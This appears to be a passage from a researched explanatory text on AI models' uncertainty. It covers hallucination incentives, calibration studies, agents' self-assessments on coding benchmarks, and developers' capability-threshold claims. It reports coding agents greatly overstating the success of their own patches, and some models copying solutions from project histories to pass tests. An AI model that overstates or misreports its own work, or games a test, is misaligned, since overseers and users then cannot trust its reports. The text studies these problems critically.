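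OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates this with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues later repeated the comparison with similar results. They also tried adding an instruction that only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
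| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Only correct answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Only correct answers count | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. It scored lower on the plain questions because it abstained, so ranking models by accuracy would penalize it for abstaining.

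Kalai and colleagues also examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for saying "I don't know". The tenth gave a little credit, but its scale could still rank that response below a fair answer with factual errors.

These findings show that grading rewards guessing, but not how much hallucination this causes. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, so developers don't decide what to release on accuracy scores alone. Models might also keep hallucinating under better grading if they can't tell their correct answers from their wrong ones.

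### Stating the cost of an error

Some school exams discourage guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −*L*. A model with probability *p* of being right expects to score

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). This is a decision threshold like the one for flood protection.

| Cost of an error (*L*) | Answer only above | Expected score at 60% | Expected score at 80% |
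|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 |

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question, because inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in the question. A model that can adapt should guess freely when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain more often when the penalty is large.

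They tried this on the SimpleQA questions in February 2026 with four models, each in its default settings. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations. The model answered each question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it said "I don't know".

| Model | Accuracy, plain question | Accuracy with agreement check | Score when told an error costs 1 | Same, with agreement check |
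|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check removed errors from all four models, but also some correct answers. A developer would therefore reject it if judging by accuracy alone, but adopt it if counting errors. When the instructions set no penalty for errors, the researchers instead asked the model to pick the better of the first and second answers, which raised accuracy slightly.

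With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. Without the agreement check, all four had negative scores at *L* = 3 and *L* = 9, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question. A negative score at *L* = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right, although the instructions had told it to answer only when it was more than 75% confident.

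SimpleQA is a hard test of obscure facts, so these scores don't show how often the models mislead people in ordinary use. Users also rarely say how much an error would matter to them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary questions without a stated rule are more realistic, and that their three categories leave out useful replies such as "I would guess 1912, but check it".

### Asking for a probability

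A model that abstains when unsure decides for the user how much confidence is enough. If it states a probability instead, each user can decide, as with a rain forecast. To test how good such probabilities are, ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each. After every answer, the model had to state the chance that the answer was right, from 0 to 100.

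A quarter of the questions involved picturing physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter required precise arithmetic, and another set asked for particular words from well-known books. The rest had practically unknowable answers, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

On the Brier score, where lower is better, someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence gets 0.1875 on average. The two best models scored 0.103, and five of the 15 scored worse than the random guesser.

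A model that gets most of the questions right can easily beat the random guesser. A better comparison is the score the model would have earned by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The last column below shows this score, which is *a*(1 − *a*) for a model with accuracy *a*.

| | Correct | Brier score | Score from always stating own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
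| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The two leading models have the same Brier score for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered more questions correctly, while Claude Opus 4.6 gained more from varying its confidence between questions. The human tester answered fewer correctly than either model but gained the most from varying confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mostly assigned its answers either about 25% or more than 80% confidence. It would have scored better by assigning 55% to every answer.

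Bigger models usually had better scores than smaller ones from the same generation. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at the low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard one. At the high setting it was 0.121, but that difference is well within the variation from run to run.

On the unknowable questions, the best models usually gave their answers a 25% probability but were right more often than that. The researchers call this underconfidence, but the wording or the choice of options may have hinted at the correct answers, since a model should be right about a quarter of the time if the answers really are unknowable.

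The human comparison rests on one volunteer, who had internet access and exactly one minute per question. One researcher wrote all the questions and has kept them private, which stops developers from training on them but also prevents outsiders from checking them. The questions are multiple choice, which is easier to score than ordinary conversation, where an answer may contain a dozen claims of varying reliability. The ranking is already dated because the test covered nothing newer than the Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 models, and developers have released newer ones since.

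### Training models to state their doubt

Developers can reward a model in training for stating accurate probabilities. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, gave a model 2*p* − *p*² points for a correct answer with stated confidence *p*, and −*p*² for a wrong one. This equals one point for being right, minus the Brier penalty. A wrong answer loses nearly a full point if the model stated it with near-certainty, but only 0.01 if it stated 10% confidence.

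After training, the model's Brier score on factual questions fell from 0.504 to 0.166, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of its errors made with more than 70% confidence fell from 89% to 4%. Lower confidence across all answers can't be the only reason for the better Brier score, because stating 36% every time would have scored about 0.23.

This kind of training doesn't always work so well. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that a similar reward improved a model's average calibration but not how well its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On a harder set of maths problems, its success rate dropped by 39%, but its average confidence fell by less than 10%.

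Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to how models state confidence before reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and developers reward the better ones. The three models they examined initially gave confidence below 50% in fewer than one response in 20, and developers can only reward a "30%" that the model actually produces. First training on examples spread evenly across the range of confidence improved both calibration and discrimination with all five reward methods they tried.

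*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a related problem with Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Cacioli had the model answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and used the number of correct answers to set the confidence it should learn to state. Following a plan he had registered in advance, he trained it only on questions where its most common answer was correct. Nearly all of those examples had a high target confidence, so the model never learned when to state low confidence. Accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points, and stated confidence became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

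Cacioli then included the other questions, which he hadn't planned to do. A randomly chosen right answer now had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 77% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 55% before any training. But almost all the model's stated confidences were now either 5% or 95%. Answers labelled 95% were right 77% of the time, and those labelled 5% were right 22% of the time. The result needs repeating, because he found it only after the planned experiment had failed.

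### Checking answers and learning from past results

Asking a model the same question several times can reveal uncertainty and requires no training. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong. Anyone who saw all three would know not to trust them. But a model can also repeat the same mistake, and the agreement then creates false confidence, as Curveball's many reports did.

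Near-perfect figures for this method may overstate how well it works in practice. Cacioli reports that ten repeated answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.999, where 1 is perfect. But he appears to have counted how many of the ten were correct, which requires an answer key. Users don't have one and can only count how many answers agree.

A developer can use past outcomes to correct a model's stated confidence without changing the model. If answers that Cacioli's model labels 95% are right 77% of the time, and those it labels 5% are right 22% of the time, the developer can show users "77%" and "22%" instead. On his figures, that would cut the Brier score from about 0.206 to 0.175. It wouldn't improve discrimination, because the same answers would still be in the higher group.

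Such corrections may fail on unfamiliar questions. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of deciding when Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized model, should answer. In the simplest, they had the model rate each of its answers as true or false, then adjusted the ratings using the results of 500 earlier questions. They also trained a separate checker on 8,000 of the model's answers and adjusted the checker in the same way.

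On new questions from the same trivia collection, the trained checker let the model answer 31% of questions instead of 20%, while the error rate among those answers fell from 23% to 14.5%. On questions from NQ-Open, another collection, the checker still beat the simpler filter, but its score was below zero, so the model would have done better by never answering. A checker's record on one collection may therefore not show how far to trust it on another. Reinforcement learning on the answering model gave no consistent gain.

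### Signals that the words leave out

Part of the problem seems to be how models turn internal information into words. As a model runs, it produces long lists of numbers, and researchers can train a simple program to predict from these whether the model's answer is right. In Cacioli's experiment, such a program scored 0.805 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The untrained model's stated confidence scored 0.554.

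Guo and colleagues also examined the inside of the model and concluded that their training had sharpened a confidence signal that was already there. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for what overrides that signal in two models of about three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They took wrong answers that a model had rated highly, replaced each with the correct answer, and traced which parts of the network had raised the model's stated confidence in the wrong one.

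A small set of components in the middle and later layers produced most of this effect, and the components were largely the same across three sets of questions. Adjusting ten of them cut one model's Brier score from 0.430 to 0.130 and the other's from 0.495 to 0.146. Some of that improvement could come from lowering confidence on every answer, which improves the score if a model is usually wrong but doesn't help users tell which answers to trust.

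This evidence comes from small models. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in a model with seven billion parameters, but the leading commercial models are probably far larger, and the best of them already state useful probabilities on ConfidenceBench. A network may also contain information that the model has not learned to express, so a gap between its internal signals and its words does not show that it is hiding its doubts as the tobacco companies did.

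### Too much doubt

Developers can accidentally train a model that never hallucinates because it never answers. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical exam questions, giving 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and a varying reward, *r*, for "I don't know". Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2. The table shows this threshold beside the results for the smaller model, Granite, which initially got 47% of answers right and 53% wrong.

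| Reward for "I don't know" | Answer only above | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% | 46% | 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% | 6% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Granite was right about 47% of the time. If it had little ability to tell which of its answers were right, it would give itself about a 47% chance on every question, and abstaining on all of them would be the best policy once the threshold passed that level. This could explain its collapse. Qwen, a larger model, still answered 59% of the questions at the highest reward. Its errors fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its correct answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48%. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so these percentages are rough.

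How much those lost answers matter depends on the user. Somebody trying to remember the name of a film would probably prefer a guess, while somebody checking a drug dose might not. Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% of SimpleQA questions right when given only the questions, and 46% when Kalai and colleagues told it that errors carried no penalty, so it had been withholding some correct answers.

Hedging every answer is no better than refusing to answer. The warning "AI can make mistakes" is true, but if it appears under every reply, it can't help anyone decide which reply to check. It is like a forecast of a 21% chance of rain every morning, but less informative because it gives no probability.

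### What users think the model knows

Better-informed models will help users only if users read the models' confidence correctly. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, showed people a model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the accuracy of the answers when they read the model's ordinary explanations. The model's internal probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than people's estimates did.

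Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. This is a particular risk with language models, which can produce a page of fluent explanation for a false answer as easily as for a true one. A detailed explanation from a human expert is at least some evidence of knowledge, because most people find it hard to invent one.

The researchers then changed the explanations so that their wording reflected the model's internal confidence. People's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling which answers were right. So users respond to expressed doubt when it varies with the chance of an error. The study used older models and exam-style questions, and people who use a chatbot every day may learn from its mistakes in ways a short experiment can't show.

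### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both treat uncertainty as a matter of honesty in the documents they publish on how their models should behave. In its Model Spec, OpenAI says it is better for a model to indicate uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong. It ranks a confident correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct answer, no answer, and a wrong answer, so unnecessary doubt counts as a fault.

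Kalai and colleagues call the ranking vague, and the arithmetic supports this. The ranking is consistent with an error penalty of either 0.01 or 99, but the first justifies answering with a 1% chance of being right and the second only with a chance above 99%. OpenAI could defend the vagueness by arguing that stakes differ between conversations. The model must still infer those stakes, however, and it could misjudge them when a user asks about a lift.

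In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its own confidence, and to avoid deliberate vagueness and needless caveats. Unlike OpenAI's ranking of outcomes, this standard concerns whether the model's words match its confidence. That is easier to test without deciding how bad an error is, because a proper score such as Brier's penalises both overstated and understated confidence.

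Neither company gives its models a fixed scale of terms like the one in Directive 203, so a user can't look up what "probably" means in a chatbot's answer. Developers could still collect thousands of answers containing the word, count how many are right, and tell users the result.

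## AI agents' reports on whether their own work succeeded

An AI agent is a language model that can also act, for example by reading files, running commands and editing code until it judges that a task is finished. Its work can be harder to check than a chatbot's answer, which is often a single sentence that the user can look up. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a login error may get back changes to four files and a message that the login now works. Checking the changes properly could take much of the time the agent saved her, so she may approve them based on the message.

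Even a model that is well calibrated on single questions can misjudge a long task, because the result depends on many steps. If a task takes 20 steps, and each has a 97% chance of being right if the earlier ones were, the task has a 54% chance of success. An agent that considered only its last step would be 97% sure. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) describes how a small early error, such as misreading an ambiguous request, can spread through the later steps and end in a confidently wrong result. Agents sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, so the real odds may be better than 54%.

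### Estimates before, during and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict whether such work succeeds. They picked 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from the histories of real software projects. In each task, an agent reads a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code. The agent succeeds if its code passes hidden tests. A typical solution changes about 100 lines in four files.

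Three models attempted the tasks, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work began, this second agent saw only the task and the existing code. During the work it saw the steps taken so far, and afterwards it saw the finished code change, or patch. It could read files but not alter them. An agent that could run its own tests might have estimated more accurately.

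| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that succeeded | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, when told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

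After attempting the tasks, all three models overestimated their success rates by at least 34 percentage points. With 100 tasks, chance could move the actual success rates by about nine points either way, far too little to explain the gap. The errors were also lopsided, with 62% of estimates for failed attempts putting the chance of success at 70% or more, but only 11% of estimates for successful attempts putting it below 30%.

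GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini both gave GPT's patches a higher chance of success than Gemini's, so favouritism may not explain GPT's higher estimates for its own patches. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches. The comparison used only 25 tasks.

The next table shows discrimination, on the scale where 0.50 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
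|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| After the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models predicted success slightly better before the work than after it, although they had less information beforehand. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. In one example, the agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the solution needed an exact setting name that it could not look up. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

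The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. The 95% interval for Claude's score was 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it, and the other models' intervals were about as wide. None of the three differences is statistically significant.

The Brier scores for these three sets of estimates ranged from 0.26 to 0.77, all worse than the 0.25 for saying "50%" every time.

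### Doubt that carried no information

Confidence fell during the work in 97% of Claude's attempts and 71% of GPT's, but it fell by similar amounts whether or not the attempt was going to succeed. A drop in confidence was therefore a poor reason to stop an agent. Claude's confidence fell slightly further in the attempts that succeeded, by 46 points compared with 38, so stopping the runs with the biggest drops would have ended some that were going to succeed.

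Gemini was a partial exception, because its discrimination rose from 0.49 at the quarter mark to 0.64 at the halfway point. It had only 22 successes, so the rise could easily be luck.

Claude's average estimate of the chance of success was 17% when it could see three-quarters of the steps, and 61% when it saw only the task and the finished patch. An organisation could get a pessimistic or an optimistic report from the same model by changing what the model sees, and neither report would be much evidence of whether the patch worked.

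### Asking for bugs

The ordinary reviewer judged whether a patch was correct. Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the reviewer to look for problems before giving an estimate. In one task, where the patch failed, the ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would still leave the new field out of its output, and gave 25%.

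Bug-hunting lowered every model's average estimate by 12 to 15 points. Among failed attempts, the share with an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. The reviewers were still overconfident by 20 to 40 points. A review cost $0.52 instead of $0.23, which is still cheap compared with an engineer's time.

Agreement among the models was a poor sign that they were right. Before the work, all three predicted the same outcome for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When they looked for bugs afterwards, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right in 38% of those cases. Confident approval from three models can be weak evidence of success if they all tend to expect it.

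### When the test itself is wrong

According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. Some of the hidden tests require details that the task never mentions, so they fail work that does what the description asks. Others check too little and pass incomplete work. A separate audit of the full set, described on the forum LessWrong in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

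If the sample was typical, about 30 of the 100 tasks were broken. Even if the agents had solved all 30 and the tests had wrongly failed every one, the true success rates would be 65% for GPT, 52% for Gemini and 57% for Claude. The estimates of 73%, 77% and 61% would still be too high, though Claude's by only 4 points. A less extreme assumption is that the tests failed everything on the broken tasks, but the agents did as well on those tasks as on the others. The true rates would then be 50%, 31% and 39%, and every model's estimate would be more than 20 points too high.

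Other flaws made the agents look better than they were. OpenAI's engineers thought the main fault in 9.4% of the public tasks was that the tests checked too little. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

So the finding of overconfidence probably still holds after the audit, although the size of the effect is now uncertain. The audit casts more doubt on the finding that the reviewers were poor at telling good patches from bad ones. No reviewer can foresee that a hidden test will require a particular name for a piece of code, so results on such tasks reflect the quality of the work less closely. The reviewers might do better on a sound benchmark.

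### What a log of past reports can correct

Telling GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs lowered its estimates by 12 points on failed attempts and 11 points on successful ones. Its calibration improved because its estimates had been too high, but it became no better at telling good patches from bad ones. Estimates from Gemini and Claude fell further on failed attempts than on successful ones (18 points against 5 for Gemini, and 16 against 8 for Claude). This would mean they had become better at telling the two apart, but both differences could be due to chance.

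If an agent is consistently too optimistic, Platt scaling is a remedy that takes less work. It uses past outcomes to fit a curve that converts each stated probability into a corrected one. Kaddour and colleagues measured miscalibration by grouping the estimates into bands and averaging the gap between the estimates and the success rate in each band. For GPT's ordinary reviews, this error was 0.42. Bug-hunting reduced it to 0.30, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.01.

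The last figure, an error of 0.01, is probably too low. In a fresh set of 100 tasks, chance alone would usually shift the success rate by several points, so an error this small suggests that the researchers fitted and tested the curve on the same tasks. The correction still clearly works better than the prompt for this model, but it leaves the estimates in the same order, so discrimination stays at 0.58.

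Suppose an agent reports either 85% or 55% confidence on each of 100 tasks, with an average of 73%, and an organisation then checks the work and finds that 35 tasks succeeded. An agent whose reports are useless for choosing between patches could produce these totals, and so could one whose reports are quite informative.

| | Reports | Successes, uninformative agent | Successes, informative agent |
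|---|---|---|---|
| Agent said 85% | 60 | 21 (35%) | 30 (50%) |
| Agent said 55% | 40 | 14 (35%) | 5 (12.5%) |
| Brier score as reported | | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Brier score after correction | | 0.23 | 0.19 |

In both cases the organisation can correct the average. It should replace the uninformative agent's reports of 85% and 55% with 35%. The corrected reports are well calibrated but don't help a manager decide which patch to trust. The organisation should read the informative agent's "85%" as 50% and its "55%" as about 12%.

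The difference matters when engineers can't check every patch. If they can check only 60 and choose the ones rated 85%, they would find 30 good patches with the informative agent and 21 with the uninformative one, the same number they could expect from picking 60 at random. No correction fitted to the log will help them find more good patches with the uninformative agent, because its ratings don't indicate which patches are more likely to be good.

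The log has to record what happened, so someone must check some of the work that the agent reported as successful. If an organisation investigates only the doubtful reports, it will never find out how often the confident ones are wrong. Even 100 reports give only a rough estimate, since 35 successes are compatible with a long-run success rate of about 26% to 45%.

A log also goes out of date as models improve. OpenAI says the best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Broken tasks make both figures unreliable, but an improvement close to that size would make a correction fitted to the older models wrong. An organisation that still read "73%" as 35% would report far too much doubt. A reviewer that always said 75% would go from very overconfident to slightly underconfident, even though it had not become better at judging patches.

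### Better predictions of failure

The whole record of an agent's work can give more information about whether it succeeded than the agent's closing statement. As a language model writes, it assigns a probability to each fragment of text. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) condensed these probabilities into 48 measurements of each run, such as how uncertain the model was in its early steps and how that changed later, and fitted a simple formula to predict success from them. The table compares a version of the formula that keeps only the most useful measurements with the agents' stated confidence on three sets of questions, which the agents answered using tools.

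| | Calibration error, stated | Same, whole record | Brier score, stated | Same, whole record | Discrimination, stated | Same, whole record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.196 | 0.140 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.523 | 0.213 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| HLE (very hard exam questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.531 | 0.090 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

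The formula improved both discrimination and calibration on the first two sets. On the hardest set, it almost eliminated the calibration error but barely changed discrimination. It seems mostly to have learned that agents usually fail those questions, which a plain log of results would also have shown.

The method needs a few hundred past runs with known outcomes and the model's internal probabilities, which most commercial services don't reveal, as Matsnev points out. The tests used questions with definite answers, and another AI model marked most of the responses, so the results may not carry over to a week's worth of programming.

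Developers can instead train the agent to forecast its own outcome. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. The training reward was based on the Brier score of these forecasts against the attempt's final outcome. On recordings of earlier attempts, discrimination, or how well the model's confidence separated successes from failures, rose from 0.52 to 0.68 in a simulated household, from 0.58 to 0.72 in a text adventure and from 0.46 to 0.85 in a simulated online shop.

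Those gains may partly reflect the fact that long attempts tend to fail. A predictor that knew only how many steps the agent had taken and how much it had written scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, beating the trained agent in two of the three comparisons. After Hathidara removed this effect statistically, the agent still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, so length did not explain all of its predictive ability.

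Hathidara then trained the agent while it acted in the simulated household. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, and its Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. But only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, so an agent that always stated a 5.7% chance of success would get a Brier score of about 0.054. As Hathidara says, much of the improvement came from learning this base rate.

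The more useful gain was in the confidence the agent stated early in a task. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest stated confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. Only about 20% of all attempts succeeded. The agent had become better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but no better at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task, except in the first few steps of the text adventure, where it improved somewhat. A manager could use such an agent's early confidence to decide which jobs to give it, but would still have to inspect the finished work.

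An agent asked to "find me a shirt" may be sure how to use the shop's website but have no idea which size to buy. A single confidence figure doesn't show whether the agent is unsure about the request or about how to carry it out, and the right response to a vague request is to ask a question. Matsnev had agents report the two kinds of doubt separately, in tests where half of the requests left out necessary details. On household tasks, these agents scored an average of 73% higher across five models than agents that gave one figure, on a combined measure of asking when necessary and not asking otherwise. The method required no training.

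### Labelling work by how far someone has checked it

An agent can also report which checks its work has passed without saying how confident it feels. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says the manuscripts belong to 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation that used about 4,000 problems.

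OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it has translated many of the proofs into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof step by step, and promises to add more. It also warns that some of the results without a Lean version could contain problems. A mathematician could therefore treat the two groups of results differently without trusting the model's opinion of its own work.

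The warning was justified the next day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42% of the main results had a Lean version. OpenAI had consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to publish, but Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) stresses that this was not an endorsement of the proofs.

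"Formally checked" means only that a computer has confirmed that a conclusion follows from the definitions someone typed in. The result may not be new or important, or even the same as the one in the accompanying paper. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof and the paper did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs, but readers who assumed that the check covered the paper would still have been misled.

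More specific labels would avoid this. The table suggests some for mathematics, with rough equivalents for code.

| Mathematical proof | Computer code |
|---|---|
| A computer has checked the proof, and a mathematician has confirmed that it matches the paper | Code passes independent tests, and an engineer has confirmed that they cover the request |
| A computer has checked a proof, but nobody has compared it with the paper | Code passes tests that the agent wrote itself |
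| The model says the proof is correct | The agent says the code works |

An organisation could log outcomes for each label and learn how often work with that label turns out to be wrong. The reviewers' estimates in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment all belong in the bottom row, no matter how high the percentage.

On 26 October, OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, rests on sound mathematics. Outsiders cannot check the claim because OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides whether it is correct.

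## AI developers' statements about what their models might be able to do

A committee of physicists may eventually determine whether OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof is correct. Developers also make claims that nobody can test directly, such as claims about whether a new model could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. Researchers can't test this by giving volunteers the model and a dangerous virus.

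Developers have to say what their models might be able to do because their safety policies depend on it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework list dangerous abilities and set a threshold for each. If a model reaches a threshold, the company has to add safeguards before releasing it, and sometimes before developing it further. One threshold, described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), is the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI rates a model "High" for biology if it could "meaningfully help" a novice to create severe biological harm.

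Tests seldom settle whether a model has crossed such a threshold. Researchers use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work, and have to guess how well success on these would carry over to a real attempt. A poor score isn't conclusive either, because better prompts or more training might reveal abilities the testers missed. People who accept the same results can still disagree about what counts as "significant" help.

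### Claude Opus 4: a result too close to the limit

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The safeguards included tighter security against theft of the model and filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed these measures, but said it "could not rule out the need".

Under Anthropic's policy, an unclear result is a reason for more protection. Anthropic said in its announcement that a model needs the higher safeguards if it reaches the threshold, or if the company has not yet established that the model is "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

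Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one of Anthropic's tests. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

The results appear in *Primers • Claude 4*, which summarises the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks. The internet group scored 25% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. Anthropic had set 2.8 as the highest acceptable ratio between the two scores, and judged the actual ratio of 2.53 too close to that limit.

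The judgement was reasonable, because the test was too imprecise to distinguish a ratio of 2.53 from the limit of 2.8 with much confidence. If the margins of 13 points are 95% intervals, a rough calculation puts the true ratio between about 1.4 and 4.4. If the internet group had scored 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.9, which is over the limit.

A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, had a ratio of 1.70, and Anthropic concluded that it was not near the threshold. Anthropic's "cannot rule out" was therefore more informative than "not ruled out" on the CDC's vaccine page, which would be true of any vaccine. With groups this small, the 1.70 must be uncertain too, but Anthropic also had results from other tests, including sessions in which experts tried to get dangerous help from each model.

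Anthropic said it might remove the extra safeguards if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Fourteen months later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still called it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes that threshold, and the company was treating its newer models "conservatively" as if they did. A provisional classification can last indefinitely when models keep improving and no test can settle the question.

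### ChatGPT agent: small gains that add up

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run programs, and rated it "High" for biology and chemistry. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports mixed results and states that the company did not have "definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold for that rating.

| Test | Result for ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|
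| Solving problems in virology experiments | No better than earlier models, but above the average human score of 40% |
| Correcting faulty laboratory instructions | Best of the models tested, but below the typical PhD scientist's 42% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | Above the 63% that marks the top fifth of PhD experts, but below the 80% that experts reached by consensus |
| Ten very hard biology questions | 4 right, compared with an average of 1.5 for the earlier model o3 |

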